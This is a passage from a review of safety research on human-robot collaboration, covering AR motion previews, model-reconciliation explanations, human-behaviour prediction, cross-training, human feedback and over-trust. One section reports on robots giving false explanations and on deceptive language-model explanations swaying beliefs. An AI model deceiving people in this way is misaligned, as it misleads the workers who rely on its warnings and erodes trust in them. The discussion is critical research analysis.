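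With the preview, participants had significantly fewer collisions, and at least half had none. Participants also helped the robot more often, for example by straightening a piece it was about to grasp. The preview saved no time, perhaps because the robot followed a fixed script and each collision added only a few seconds to a job of about ten minutes.

Because it counted collisions, this experiment gives more direct evidence about safety than most experiments on robot motion, which collect opinions and guesses. However, the count included collisions with objects as well as people, and 12 participants is a small sample. Participants also started each of the robot's actions by pressing a lever, so they always knew when it would move, and the preview showed them only where. A three-second warning could be even more useful at the bench, where the arm can start by itself, but the experiment did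 not test this.

The thesis *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) cites a larger gain in efficiency from a study by Hietanen and colleagues. Displaying the safety zones and the robot's intentions cut the robot's idle time by more than half and the total time by 20–24%. But the study compared this setup with workstations where the person and the robot did not collaborate, so the display may account for only part of the gain.

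A display can also take up the attention it is supposed to free. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, compared augmented reality (AR) glasses with a phone that showed the same information. Thirty people, 15 with each device, walked between tables in a cluttered room to solve word puzzles while a four-legged robot searched for the next table they should visit. The glasses marked the robot's position even when furniture hid it, and drew the next 4.5 m of its path on the floor. Three times, the researchers paused the task, blanked the participants' view and asked what was around them and what would happen next.

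At the first pause, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. But people with glasses were not significantly better at predicting the robot's behavior, including whether it could hit them if they stood still. The glasses also did not help people notice hazards, such as a remote-control car crossing their path, an obstacle at head height and a person walking into the room.

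Eye tracking suggests why. The table shows how participants divided the time their eyes were fixed on something.

| Where they looked | AR glasses | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 35% | 65% |
| Graphics overlaid on the room | 28% | None |
| The room itself | 30% | 29% |

People with glasses spent much less time on the map, but they spent most of the time they saved looking at the graphics. Qu and colleagues recommend showing fewer graphics, such as signs at key points instead of a continuous line along the floor. They also expect people will need to look at the graphics less as they get used to them, which a one-hour session could not show. Both groups wore a headset that restricted their side vision, so people without one might notice more hazards. At the bench, it may be better to show a path only when the arm is about to do something unusual.

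### Model reconciliation

A lamp can signal only the conditions its designer thought of. A robot can also surprise a worker because its program contains a fact she does not know. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for finding which fact to tell her. The method, called model reconciliation, explains a plan by correcting only the parts of a person's model that make the plan look wrong.

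The method uses two models. *M*ᵣ is the robot's own model of the task, including the current situation, the goal, and what each action requires and costs. *M*ₕ is the robot's estimate of what the person believes about these things, which makes it a second-order model. Let *C*(*π*, *M*) be the cost of a plan *π* according to model *M*, and let *C*\*(*M*) be the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The robot chooses a plan with the lowest cost in its own model, so *C*(*π*, *M*ᵣ) = *C*\*(*M*ᵣ). If *C*(*π*, *M*ₕ) is greater than *C*\*(*M*ₕ), the person can think of a better plan and will wonder what the robot is doing.

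An explanation *E* is a set of corrections to the person's model. It is complete if the robot's plan is the cheapest one in the corrected model:

*C*(*π*, *M*ₕ + *E*) = *C*\*(*M*ₕ + *E*)

Every correction must make the person's model match the robot's on some point, so the robot cannot justify its plan with a claim that its own model contradicts. A program starts from the person's model, *M*ₕ, and tries sets of corrections until it finds the smallest one that meets the condition.

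The paper's example is a mobile robot called Fetch, which may topple over if it drives without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. Someone who does not know this will see the tucking as a waste of time. The smallest explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. It omits the torso because tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the plan makes sense without mentioning it. But a person who hears only this explanation may still believe that the robot can drive safely with its torso raised.

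### The hot fixture

Suppose a fixture at the bench heats bearings so that they expand and slide onto a shaft. The arm normally carries gears straight across the fixture, which takes two seconds. Today the fixture is hot, and the heat would wear out the rubber pads on the gripper. The engineers count that wear as 18 seconds of work, so the direct route counts as 20 seconds and a five-second detour is better.

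The worker knows that heat ruins the pads, but not that the fixture is on. When the arm swings wide, she thinks it is faulty and reaches across the fixture to take the gear out of the gripper, so she could be burned as well as hit by the arm.

Her model differs from the robot's in two other ways. She does not know that the bolts are now in a different bin or that the next gearbox is larger. The table shows how the routes look to her after different corrections.

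| Correction | Direct route | Detour | Does the detour look best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | No |
| The bolts are in a different bin | 2 | 5 | No |
| The next gearbox is larger | 2 | 5 | No |
| The fixture is hot | 20 | 5 | Yes |
| All three | 20 | 5 | Yes |

The smallest complete explanation is therefore "The fixture is hot."

The arm could instead take the direct route, which she expects, and accept the wear on the pads. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two options. Their program chooses the plan and explanation that minimize

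|*E*| + *α* × (*C*(*π*, *M*ᵣ) − *C*\*(*M*ᵣ))

where |*E*| is the number of corrections and *α* sets how heavily extra cost counts against them. The plan must still be the cheapest in the person's corrected model. Without that condition, the arm could take the detour in silence at a score of zero.

The detour with its explanation scores 1. The direct route needs no explanation, but its cost is 15 higher than the detour's, so it scores 15*α*. The two are equal when *α* is 1/15. If listening to one correction takes the worker three seconds, each extra second of cost counts as a third of a correction, so *α* is 1/3. The direct route then scores 5, and the arm should take the detour and explain it. The case for explaining is stronger if the arm repeats the trip, because she needs to hear about the heat only once, while the direct route adds 15 to the cost every time.

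The formula does not include the risk of injury. If the arm takes the direct route, its movement looks normal, but she still believes the fixture is cold. Seeing the gripper pass over it may even strengthen that belief, and she could later rest her hand on it. A plan that matches her expectations can leave a dangerous belief in place, so the designer should include that danger in the formula as a penalty for saying nothing.

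Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested explanations of this kind in an empirical study also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In a mock search-and-rescue game, 27 people looked at a robot's route on a map that might be out of date and judged whether it was the best route available. They could ask for an explanation at a small cost in points. The results show how much it can cost to avoid explaining:

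| Plan | Average plan cost | Average number of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Best on the person's map | 16 | None |

Most people who received an explanation judged the route correctly. Players asked for fewer explanations when the robot took the route they expected, which was the best one on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. The researchers attribute these requests partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of working out the best route. The players sat at a screen with time to think, so the study does not show whether an explanation would stop someone from reaching toward a moving arm.

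### Explaining a safety stop

A safeguard can itself cause a surprise, because an arm that has stopped for a sensor looks much like one that has broken down. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration*, propose explaining such a stop through the constraint that triggered it. Whenever the controller chooses an action, it records the positions and conditions of the people, the robot and the surroundings, the safety limits in force, and any limit that the situation breaks. A worker can then ask three kinds of question:

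| Question | How the program finds the answer |
|---|---|
| "Why did you stop?" | It looks up the constraint that triggered the stop. |
| "Why didn't you continue?" | It finds the limit that continuing would break. |
| "What if I step back?" | It checks the imagined situation against the same limits. |

In one example, a forklift on a construction site blocks a robot's view while a worker moves behind stacked materials. The robot's visibility score falls to 0.52, below the minimum of 0.6, so it slows down. If the worker asks why, the program reports that the robot could not see well enough.

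The explanation comes from the same record that controlled the robot, which is an advantage over a separate program that composes plausible reasons afterwards. Asking a question also cannot loosen a safety limit. The "what if" question could be especially useful at the bench. The worker could ask what would happen if she freed the stuck part, and learn that the arm would start moving immediately.

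In one of the proposal's examples, a robot stops because a worker has come within 1.5 m, while in another a robot offers to follow a worker who stays within 1 m of it. Xu and colleagues do not explain how a controller would reconcile these rules, and a real installation would need a separate risk assessment for following someone so closely. They demonstrated the method in a simulated scenario but did not test it with users, so there is no evidence yet that workers would understand a stop better or behave more safely.

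### When the robot is wrong

An explanation can also reveal a mistake in the robot's model. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system that lets the user correct such mistakes, for a wheelchair-mounted arm that helps people with motor impairments. The user asks in ordinary language why the robot cannot do something. A large language model compares the question with the robot's records to find the disagreement, which can take four forms:

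- The robot has no record of that kind of object.
- It knows the object but has not detected it in the room.
- It has never learned the action.
- It knows the action, but some condition for it is not met.

If the robot will not open a drawer because its records list it as already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the program changes the record. If the robot has not detected a cup, the program can suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view, or add the cup to the records.

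The researchers tested the system in simulation on 40 episodes, three times each. It correctly explained every case in which the robot had not detected an object. It was right about unmet conditions 79% of the time and suggested a correct recovery 78% of the time. Some errors came from odd names in the robot's database. For example, the database listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes misidentified it as an IKEA bag. A dictionary of such names raised the accuracy for unmet conditions to 92%. One of the researchers and a language model graded the answers, and the team has not yet run a user study.

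The system does not need a full model of the user, because the user's question shows where the two models differ. But this works only if the user asks. The worker at the bench reaches in because she is sure the arm is faulty, so she has no reason to ask. Letting users overwrite the robot's records is also risky, since the user may be mistaken. If the worker insists that the fixture is cold, the program should check a temperature sensor before it accepts the correction.

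### Wrong estimates, late explanations and lies

The original method assumes that the robot has the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged that a real robot would have to learn the person's model. If its estimate is wrong, the method can fail silently. Suppose the arm announced before the shift change that the fixture was hot, and its program wrongly assumes that the new worker heard the message. The arm then finds nothing to explain, and its detour surprises her.

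One response, described in the review *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), is to give explanations that work whichever of several possible models the person has. If the arm's program cannot determine whether the worker knows about the heat, its explanation includes the heat. However, explanations grow longer when there is more uncertainty about what she knows. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) examines whether a robot would have to reveal everything in the extreme case where it has no model of the user. For a known hazard such as the fixture, a warning light that comes on with the heat avoids the problem because it informs everyone who can see it and does not require an estimate of what they know.

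Even with a correct estimate, several explanations may have the same length. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that people value some of them more than others. If a trolley also blocks the direct route, "There is a trolley in the way" justifies the detour just as well as "The fixture is hot", but only the heat warning protects the worker's hand. A designer can make the method favor safety warnings by giving those corrections the lowest weights.

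Timing is harder to fix, because a worker who thinks the arm is faulty can reach it in about a second, which is hardly enough time to hear a short sentence and pull back. So the explanation has to come before the arm leaves the path she expects, as the hologram did in the chair experiment. If it comes later, her safety depends on the safeguards. Messages that come too often interrupt her work, and she may stop listening to them.

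False explanations are a danger because they can be shorter than true ones. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that a program can give false explanations if its designer drops the rule that corrections must agree with the robot's own model. In their example, a rescuer takes a roundabout route because of several piles of rubble. A true explanation has to mention every pile, but falsely saying that one door is blocked justifies the route in a single correction. They also asked 147 people about this and other ways of misleading a teammate for the good of the team. Most were clearly for or against, and people were more willing to mislead a robot than a human. The survey measured attitudes to imagined situations, so it does not show how lying would affect safety.

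If the arm at the bench announced that it was taking the detour to recalibrate its motors, the worker would stop thinking it was faulty, but she would still believe that the fixture was cold. The rule against contradicting the robot's model prevents this kind of lie, but not errors from causes such as a broken temperature sensor.

Language models add another source of error because they can produce wrong explanations that sound as convincing as right ones. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. That study did not involve robots, but it is a reason to take explanations of safety stops directly from the controller's records. The survey *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) also warns that a robot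 that only lies would destroy trust in its explanations. Even one lie might make a worker ignore a later warning that the fixture is hot.

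## Robots that model people, and people and robots trained together

Signals and explanations correct the worker's model of the robot arm. The arm's controller also relies on a model of the worker, which engineers can improve by describing more accurately how people choose and move. Engineers can also have the worker and the robot practise together until they have adapted to each other.

### Predicting what a person will choose

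The usual starting point is the *noisily rational* model. It assumes that people tend to pick the best option but sometimes don't, and that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The probability that a person chooses action *a* is

*P*(*a*) = exp(*θR*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*θR*(*a*′))

where *R*(*a*) is the expected reward of the action, the sum runs over all the actions open to her, and *θ* sets how reliably she picks the best one. At *θ* = 0 she chooses at random. The formula for legible motion has the same form with the roles reversed, since there the person expects the robot to prefer cheap paths.

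Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, tested the model on a task in which a person and a robot arm stack cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 0.2 × 105 = 21 points on average. With *θ* = 1, the probability that the person builds the unstable tower is

exp(21) / (exp(21) + exp(20)) ≈ 0.73

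A larger *θ* raises this figure and a smaller *θ* moves it toward 0.5, but no value of *θ* makes the stable tower the more likely choice. In the laboratory, people built the stable tower in 75% of trials.

The researchers' alternative, a *risk-aware* model, comes from cumulative prospect theory, a description of how people choose between gambles. It replaces each reward and probability with the value a person seems to give it. For gains, the formulas are

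*v*(*R*) = *R*^*α* and *w*(*p*) = *p*^*γ* / (*p*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*)^(1/*γ*)

If *α* is less than 1, doubling a reward less than doubles its appeal. If *γ* is less than 1, small probabilities count for more than they should. Losses have their own versions of both parameters, plus a factor for how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. Suppose *α* = 0.5 and *γ* = 1, so that the person doesn't distort probabilities. The stable tower is worth √20 ≈ 4.5 to her and the unstable one 0.2 × √105 ≈ 2.0, and with *θ* = 1 she builds the stable tower 92% of the time.

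The result depends heavily on these numbers. With the typical values that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 (*α* = 0.88 and *γ* = 0.61), the unstable tower still scores higher, at about 15.7 to 14.0. The risk-aware model therefore predicts caution in this game only after it is fitted to cautious people. Kwon and colleagues fitted it to the choices of 50 people in an online survey, and it matched those choices much better than the noisily rational model did. But they measured the match on the same choices they had used for fitting, which favors the risk-aware model because it has more adjustable numbers. They acknowledge that it could overfit when data are scarce.

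Ten people then built towers with a real robot arm. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with a robot that used the noisily rational model and one with a robot that used the risk-aware model. The robot using the noisily rational model often reached for the cup the person wanted, then had to plan a new path. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the robot's hand traveled a shorter distance.

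Kwon and colleagues used that distance to measure safety, reasoning that interference made the robot's path longer. The measure is indirect because the robot may take a longer path to avoid someone's hand, or hit the hand while taking a short one. They did not report contacts, the gap between hand and gripper, or the robot's speed when the two were close. The experiment shows smoother teamwork and gives some reason to expect fewer conflicts over the same cup.

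A model of this kind also needs to include what is at stake for the person. In the tower game, the researchers set the points. At the bench, a worker who finds a stuck part can press stop and lose some time, or reach in and probably lose nothing but risk losing a finger. Nobody knows how much weight she gives these outcomes, and it may change when she is behind schedule.

### Planning for several kinds of person

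If the engineers cannot tell which model fits the worker, the robot can plan for several at once. You and colleagues studied a robot and a human partner who have to meet at a broken device. Predicting what the person will do requires knowing the robot's plan, which cannot be made without that prediction. To get around this, they temporarily supposed that the person controls both bodies. A program calculates the value of every combination of human and robot actions, converts the values into probabilities with a formula like the one above, and keeps only the human part.

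The result is a kind of flow chart that gives the probability of each human action at each point in the job. The program makes one for every goal the person might have, then calculates the robot plan that does best on average across all the goals. In the test, the person might prefer to repair either the left or the right device first. The robot started by giving each preference a 50% probability and could revise these probabilities as the person moved.

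The plan worked for simulated people whichever preference they had, provided the flow charts were detailed enough. One chart limited to 50 points ran out after 13 steps of a job that took 15. The score counted repairs and wasted moves. The person and the robot had to stand on the same square of the grid to make a repair, and this caused no harm in the simulation, so the test measured teamwork and could not have measured safety.

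Planning for a range of behavior protects the worker only if her actions fall within that range. If every flow chart shows her only fastening bolts and fetching tools, none of them covers her reaching into the tray to free a part.

### Noticing that a forecast is failing

A robot can also monitor how well its own predictions are doing. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) did this with *β*, the number that sets how reliably people choose the best action. Other researchers treat *β* as a measure of how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's current behavior. For example, someone who walks around a coffee spill that the robot cannot detect looks irrational only because the robot's model leaves out the spill.

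Their program assigns a probability to each of about ten values of *β* and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule every time it measures her movement. Older observations gradually lose weight, so the program's confidence can recover after it falls.

A simplified version for the bench needs only two values of *β*. Suppose the controller predicts that the worker's hand will go to the tool rack. At each step the hand can move toward the rack, sideways or toward the tray, and the controller assigns these moves penalties of 0, 1 and 2. If the model fits her well (*β* = 3), the probabilities of the moves are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. If it fits her badly (*β* = 0.1), they are 37%, 33% and 30%. The controller initially assigns a 99% probability to the model fitting her well. Her hand then moves sideways three times.

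| Sideways moves so far | Probability that the model fits | Next move is toward the rack | Next move is toward the tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 94% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 93% | 91% | 2% |
| 2 | 67% | 76% | 10% |
| 3 | 22% | 50% | 23% |

Fisac and colleagues had their robot reject any position where the predicted chance of a collision was above 1%. If a hand moving toward the tray counts as a possible collision, the arm may enter the tray at the start but not after the first sideways move. The controller only has to detect that the person is not moving as predicted and then leave more room, without working out what she is doing.

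To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation of a small drone crossing the same room. They compared this adaptive drone with two drones whose confidence never changed, one always high and one always low. When people walked straight to a goal on the drones' list, all three performed about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the drones had no information about, the adaptive drone stayed farther away from them than the other two did and arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal missing from the list, all three kept similar distances, and the adaptive drone arrived several seconds sooner.

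The measure of safety was the smallest distance between drone and person during each crossing. This distance is a much better indicator of injury risk than the length of a robot's path, though it is still a stand-in. It improved in only one of the three settings. The walkers were recordings, so they could not react to the drone. The researchers also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration.

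The program calculates the chance of collision at each moment of the plan and compares only the highest figure with the 1% limit, so the risk over the whole plan can exceed 1%. For example, a plan with a 0.9% chance of collision at each of five moments passes, although the total could be as high as 4.5%. Fisac and colleagues accept that this method tends to underestimate the risk, and rely on the robot to replan as the risk becomes clearer.

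A forecast is also a weaker basis for safety than worst-case separation, which allows for a person approaching at 1.6 m/s whatever she intends. If the forecast replaced that rule, an unlikely movement could injure her. If it only helps the robot choose among paths that already satisfy the rule, a bad forecast only wastes time. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) reports that such planning improved efficiency by as much as 60% over standard methods in simulations and real trials. Its robot changes its path as the person moves, using a cost function that accounts for safety, so it has to slow down less often. The 60% figure measures productivity, and safety was a condition to meet rather than an outcome that improved.

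People are hardest to predict when their attention fails. *A Study on the Effects of Cognitive Overloading and Distractions*, which concerns robots that help people dress, notes that research on prediction typically assumes that a person's readiness to cooperate doesn't change. But a worker interrupted by a colleague may stop halfway through a handover. The confidence method would detect this only after her movement changed.

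A 2026 review in the *International Journal of Production Research* found similar gaps. According to Safety Solutions' *Ways manufacturers can make human-robot collaboration safer* (2026), the review divides prediction methods into those that learn from sensor data, those built on rules of physical motion and interaction, and hybrids of the two, and it considers hybrids the most promising. It lists problems including the variability of human behavior, too little attention to trust, workload and mental state, and the lack of standard datasets that combine several kinds of sensor. Without such datasets, researchers who test predictors on different recordings cannot easily tell whose is better.

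### Putting mistakes into the safety analysis

Data are least helpful for rare mistakes, because few recordings contain them. Formal analysis can include a mistake even when no one knows how often people make it. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) reviews ways to represent a person in such an analysis and argues that a realistic model has to include errors.

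In earlier work, she and her colleagues started from a list of errors classified by what an observer would see. A person may skip a step, repeat it, do it too early or too late, or do two steps in the wrong order. They expressed the simple errors in temporal logic, a notation for stating what happens before or after something else and what is always true. They added these errors to a model of the whole installation and checked the model against a physical safety property.

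At the bench, a checking program could try a run in which the worker reaches for the next part one step early. If the arm can strike her hand in that run, the program reports the sequence of events, and the engineers can change the arm's program or add a safeguard. Unlike Rushby's method, which represented what a pilot believed, Askarpour's represents only what the worker does. It therefore covers the early reach whether she misread the arm's state or was in a hurry, but it cannot show whether a lamp that corrected her belief would have prevented the error.

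The number of cases grows quickly. A job with ten steps and six possible errors at each has 60 possible runs with one error and 1,620 with errors at two different steps, even before counting the arm's positions. The check also covers only the errors on the list.

Adding probabilities would let designers focus on the more likely errors, and perhaps save money on protection against hazards that almost never arise. Askarpour points out that this requires large and reliable datasets. Some existing datasets come from mobile phones and GPS, which can show that someone crossed a room but not that they were handing a part to a gripper. Her approach is unusual in this field because it addresses physical safety directly, although its proofs, like Rushby's, apply only to a model.

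### Keeping out of a person's way

Lasota and Shah tested whether people benefit when a robot plans around their movements. Participants did a task beside a robot that adapted its motion to them and beside one that always took the shortest path. With the adaptive robot, the distance between person and robot was 15.1% greater, and participants said they felt safer and more comfortable. They also finished the task 5.57% faster. Person and robot moved at the same time for 19.9% longer, and the robot was idle for 17.3% less time and the person for 2.96% less.

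Separation is a physical measure that bears on safety, and here it improved along with teamwork. The two could have traded off, since a robot can always keep its distance by waiting. But the gain is modest in absolute terms. If the gap had been 40 cm, a 15.1% increase would add about 6 cm, which an arm moving at 1 m/s covers in 0.06 seconds. That is far too short for a person to react, so the benefit would have to come from fewer close encounters rather than more time to escape. The closest approach also matters more for injury than the typical distance, and the headline results include no count of contacts or near-misses.

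*Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024) describes a robot that adjusts its speed and movements while sensors track how close the operator is and how wide her pupils are, a sign of mental effort. Participants had a lower mental workload with this robot than with one that did not adapt, and they reported more comfort, safety and trust. These results are useful for people who spend all day beside a robot, but the safety result concerns how safe participants felt, and people can feel safe even when a robot is about to hit them.

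### Training by swapping roles

In all of these methods, the robot's model adapts to the person. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-robot cross-training*, also gave the person a chance to adapt to the robot. In cross-training, a technique from human teams, members learn each other's jobs by doing them. In the experiment, the person placed screws and an industrial robot drilled them. The person first trained with a virtual robot in a virtual workshop, where the two could switch jobs safely, and then did the task with the real robot.

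The robot's program represents the job as a set of states, such as "two screws placed, one drilled". It stores the probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that the job moves from state *s* to state *s*′ when the robot takes action *a*, and the reward *R*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. Only the person's choices are uncertain in this task, so *T* amounts to a model of the person. The program uses *T* and *R* to calculate a *policy*, which assigns the robot an action in every state so as to earn the most reward over time.

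Each round of training has two phases:

1. The person places screws while the robot drills. The program counts what the person does in each state and updates *T*.
2. They swap. The person drills, and the program places screws in the way that *T* predicts the person would. Each time the person chooses a drilling action, the program adds a fixed amount to its reward in that state.

The program then recalculates the policy, and the next round begins. Suppose the designer's initial guess counts as ten observations, and in five of them the person places the next screw while the robot is drilling. If a new worker does this four times out of four, the estimate rises from 5/10 (50%) to 9/14 (64%). When she does the drilling, the robot learns from her choices when she wants it to drill.

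After the training, participants went through the job state by state and marked what they wanted the robot to do. The similarity of the two models is the fraction of the job's required drilling actions on which the participant's choice matches the robot's policy. If the job has three screws and the two match on two, the score is 0.67.

Thirty-six people took part. A second group, used for comparison, always placed the screws and rated each robot action as good, neutral or bad, a standard way of training a robot by reward. The researchers started every robot with a policy that differed from what its partner preferred. Average similarity reached 0.96 with cross-training and 0.75 with ratings. People who had cross-trained also agreed more that they trusted the robot "to do the right thing at the right time", averaging 3.84 out of 5 against 2.82 for those who gave ratings.

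To compare how smoothly the teams worked, the researchers used only the 20 participants who preferred to place one screw while the robot drilled another.

| Average during the real task | Cross-training | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Person and robot both moving | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Person idle | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Robot idle | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |

After cross-training, the person and the robot moved at the same time for 71% longer. Nikolaidis and Shah describe the person's idle time as 41% lower, but by the reported figures the other group waited 41% longer, which makes the cross-trained group's idle time 29% lower. Some people waited because they did not know what the robot would do next, and others because it had not learned what they wanted.

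None of these measures is a safety outcome, and a better score on some of them could mean less safety. A person and a robot who move at the same time have more chances to collide if one of them is wrong. Some people in the ratings group stood back while the robot was moving. The researchers suggest that cross-training may reduce fear and tension, which is plausible, but standing back is also a sensible precaution when a person cannot predict the robot. Whether it is wise to stop standing back depends on how accurate the person's new expectations are.

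The similarity score cannot settle that, because it measures only whether the robot drills in the order the person *wants*. It does not cover the robot's path, speed, or behavior after a fault. The trial also cannot separate the effects of what the robots learned from the effects of what the people learned. The cross-trained robots had learned better policies, so their partners may have worked more smoothly without learning anything about robots.

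As a by-product, the program can calculate its uncertainty about the person's next action, called the entropy rate, which could be directly useful for safety. Among the 28 people who kept the same preference throughout, the entropy rate fell further with cross-training. Among those who cross-trained, it also differed significantly between people who kept their preference and people who changed it. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015) discusses using such a measure to detect human errors as they happen. A rise in uncertainty could make the arm slow down, much as a loss of confidence does in the method of Fisac and colleagues.

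### Robots that share one model with each other

When a person works with several robots, it also matters what the robots know about each other. Gervits and colleagues (2020) studied a team of one person and several robots on a simulated spaceship. *Towards Genuine Robot Teammates*, by Edgar, Aygun and colleagues, builds on that experiment and reports that teams performed tasks better and more efficiently when the robots pooled their knowledge in one shared mental model than when they had none.

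In the follow-up, two simulated robots patrol a ship with three wings, each with 24 power tubes that gradually fail. A failing tube is lost unless the team repairs it within 90 seconds. The person has to switch the tube off before a robot can repair it, and also has to record a rover's messages on a map. Both robots read and write to the same data store, which holds the condition of the tubes, the robots' goals, and a record of who told whom what, and when.

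All the robots had this store. The reactive robots, modeled on those of Gervits and colleagues, spoke only when the person asked them something. The proactive robots reported failing tubes, offered to repair them, and reminded the person to switch them off. The proactive robots improved performance and reduced the person's workload, as measured by pupil size.

Neither experiment measured safety, and nobody could be hurt in a simulation. The robots also share a mental model with each other more than with the person. If one robot has just reported a failing tube, the other assumes the person knows and stays silent, though it may repeat the report if the tube is still failing half a minute later. That delay is reasonable for a power tube, but at the bench it is too long to wait to find out that the worker missed a warning.

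A common store could still help in a factory. If a sensor on one arm detects the worker's hand in the tray, a second arm across the bench could use that information. This benefit would not depend on what the worker believes, and it would be easy to test by counting how often either arm enters a space she occupies.

### Learning from people's feedback

Training robots with ratings like those Nikolaidis and Shah used for comparison has since become a large field, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people's judgments of a robot's behavior serve as its reward. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) screened 199 publications and reviewed 20 in which real people trained robots and the researchers measured how the people and robots affected each other. Four looked at robot actions that affect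 safety, such as collisions. Five measured mental workload, one measured trust, and one measured whether people felt safe. Most of this work instead shows how well robots learn and how satisfied people are. About half of the 20 were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants.

The same researchers ran an experiment on when to ask for feedback. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted objects from crates while a humanoid robot delivered and removed the crates, crossing the paths of two other robots. Participants judged whether the humanoid kept enough distance from others. The question appeared for 21 of them after every third crate the humanoid took away, while the other 23 opened it whenever they liked.

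The prompted group gave about nine answers each, compared with about five in the voluntary group, with no clear difference in workload. But 93% of the prompted answers were favorable, compared with 78% of the voluntary ones. The voluntary answers also corresponded much more closely to how safe people said they had felt. Weaker evidence suggested that they also better reflected how close the robot had come to hitting the participant, calculated from its distance and speed. Someone who felt crowded a minute ago may still approve when the question appears, because the robot has just finished a delivery without trouble.

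A robot trained on the prompted answers would learn that it was almost always far enough away. Coroiu and colleagues point out that every distance may have seemed "sufficient" because an automatic stop kept the robots from coming within a metre of anyone. With voluntary feedback, silence may again mean only that the worker was not watching. The researchers excluded four people who gave no feedback. No robot in the experiment learned from the answers, so the experiment does not show whether better timing would make a robot keep a safer distance.

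## Over-trust, and robots whose behaviour changes

A worker can feel safe beside a robot when she isn't. *Physical safety* depends on facts such as the arm's speed, its distance from her hand and the reliability of its brakes. *Perceived safety* is her sense of how much danger she is in. Perceived safety matters for its own sake because constant unease is a strain, but it can change while the physical danger stays the same.

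In *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* (Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues, 2022), 48 people worked beside a robot arm that always ran under speed and separation monitoring. One type of controller kept the arm on a fixed path and slowed it when the person came near, while the other continuously replanned the path to save time. People felt safer with the fixed path, even though the replanning controller followed a slightly stricter version of the separation rule. They also felt safer as the session went on, although the safeguard stayed the same. Slowing the arm whenever a person's heart rate rose lengthened the task and did not make people feel safer.

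Comfort becomes dangerous when the worker acts on it. *Over-trust* is reliance on a robot beyond what its real abilities justify. For example, she may reach into the tray because the arm has always paused for her hand, when in fact it pauses only if a camera can see her fingers. To judge whether trust is well placed, Pagliarani and colleagues use three measures that the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See described in 2004:

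| Measure | Question | A failure at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Does her trust match the robot's ability? | The gripper drops one tool in 20, and she rests her other hand under it as if it never did. |
| Resolution | Does her trust change when the ability changes? | The gripper holds 90% of dry parts but only 60% of oily ones, and she watches it equally little with both. |
| Specificity | Does her trust attach to the right function, mode and moment? | The arm hands over tools reliably, so she assumes it will also notice her hand in the tray. |

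Trust can be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution. If half the parts are oily and the gripper drops those more often, it may still hold 75% of parts overall. An operator who expects it to hold 75% of each kind is right on average, but too confident with the oily parts and too cautious with the dry ones.

### Following a robot that has failed

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to test whether people would still follow a robot that had made mistakes. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher used a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to lead each of 42 volunteers to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles. For others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. Smoke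 then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had used to enter.

In the main comparison, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, only obvious errors during the emergency made people doubt the robot, and some still followed it toward a dark room with furniture blocking the way. An error at the critical moment might also make a worker at the bench doubt the robot, but her hand could already be in the gripper.

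The researchers suspected that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. But other explanations are less worrying, and several appear in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* The volunteers may have guessed they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. A later paper from the same line of research, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), acknowledges that many factors remained unexplored.

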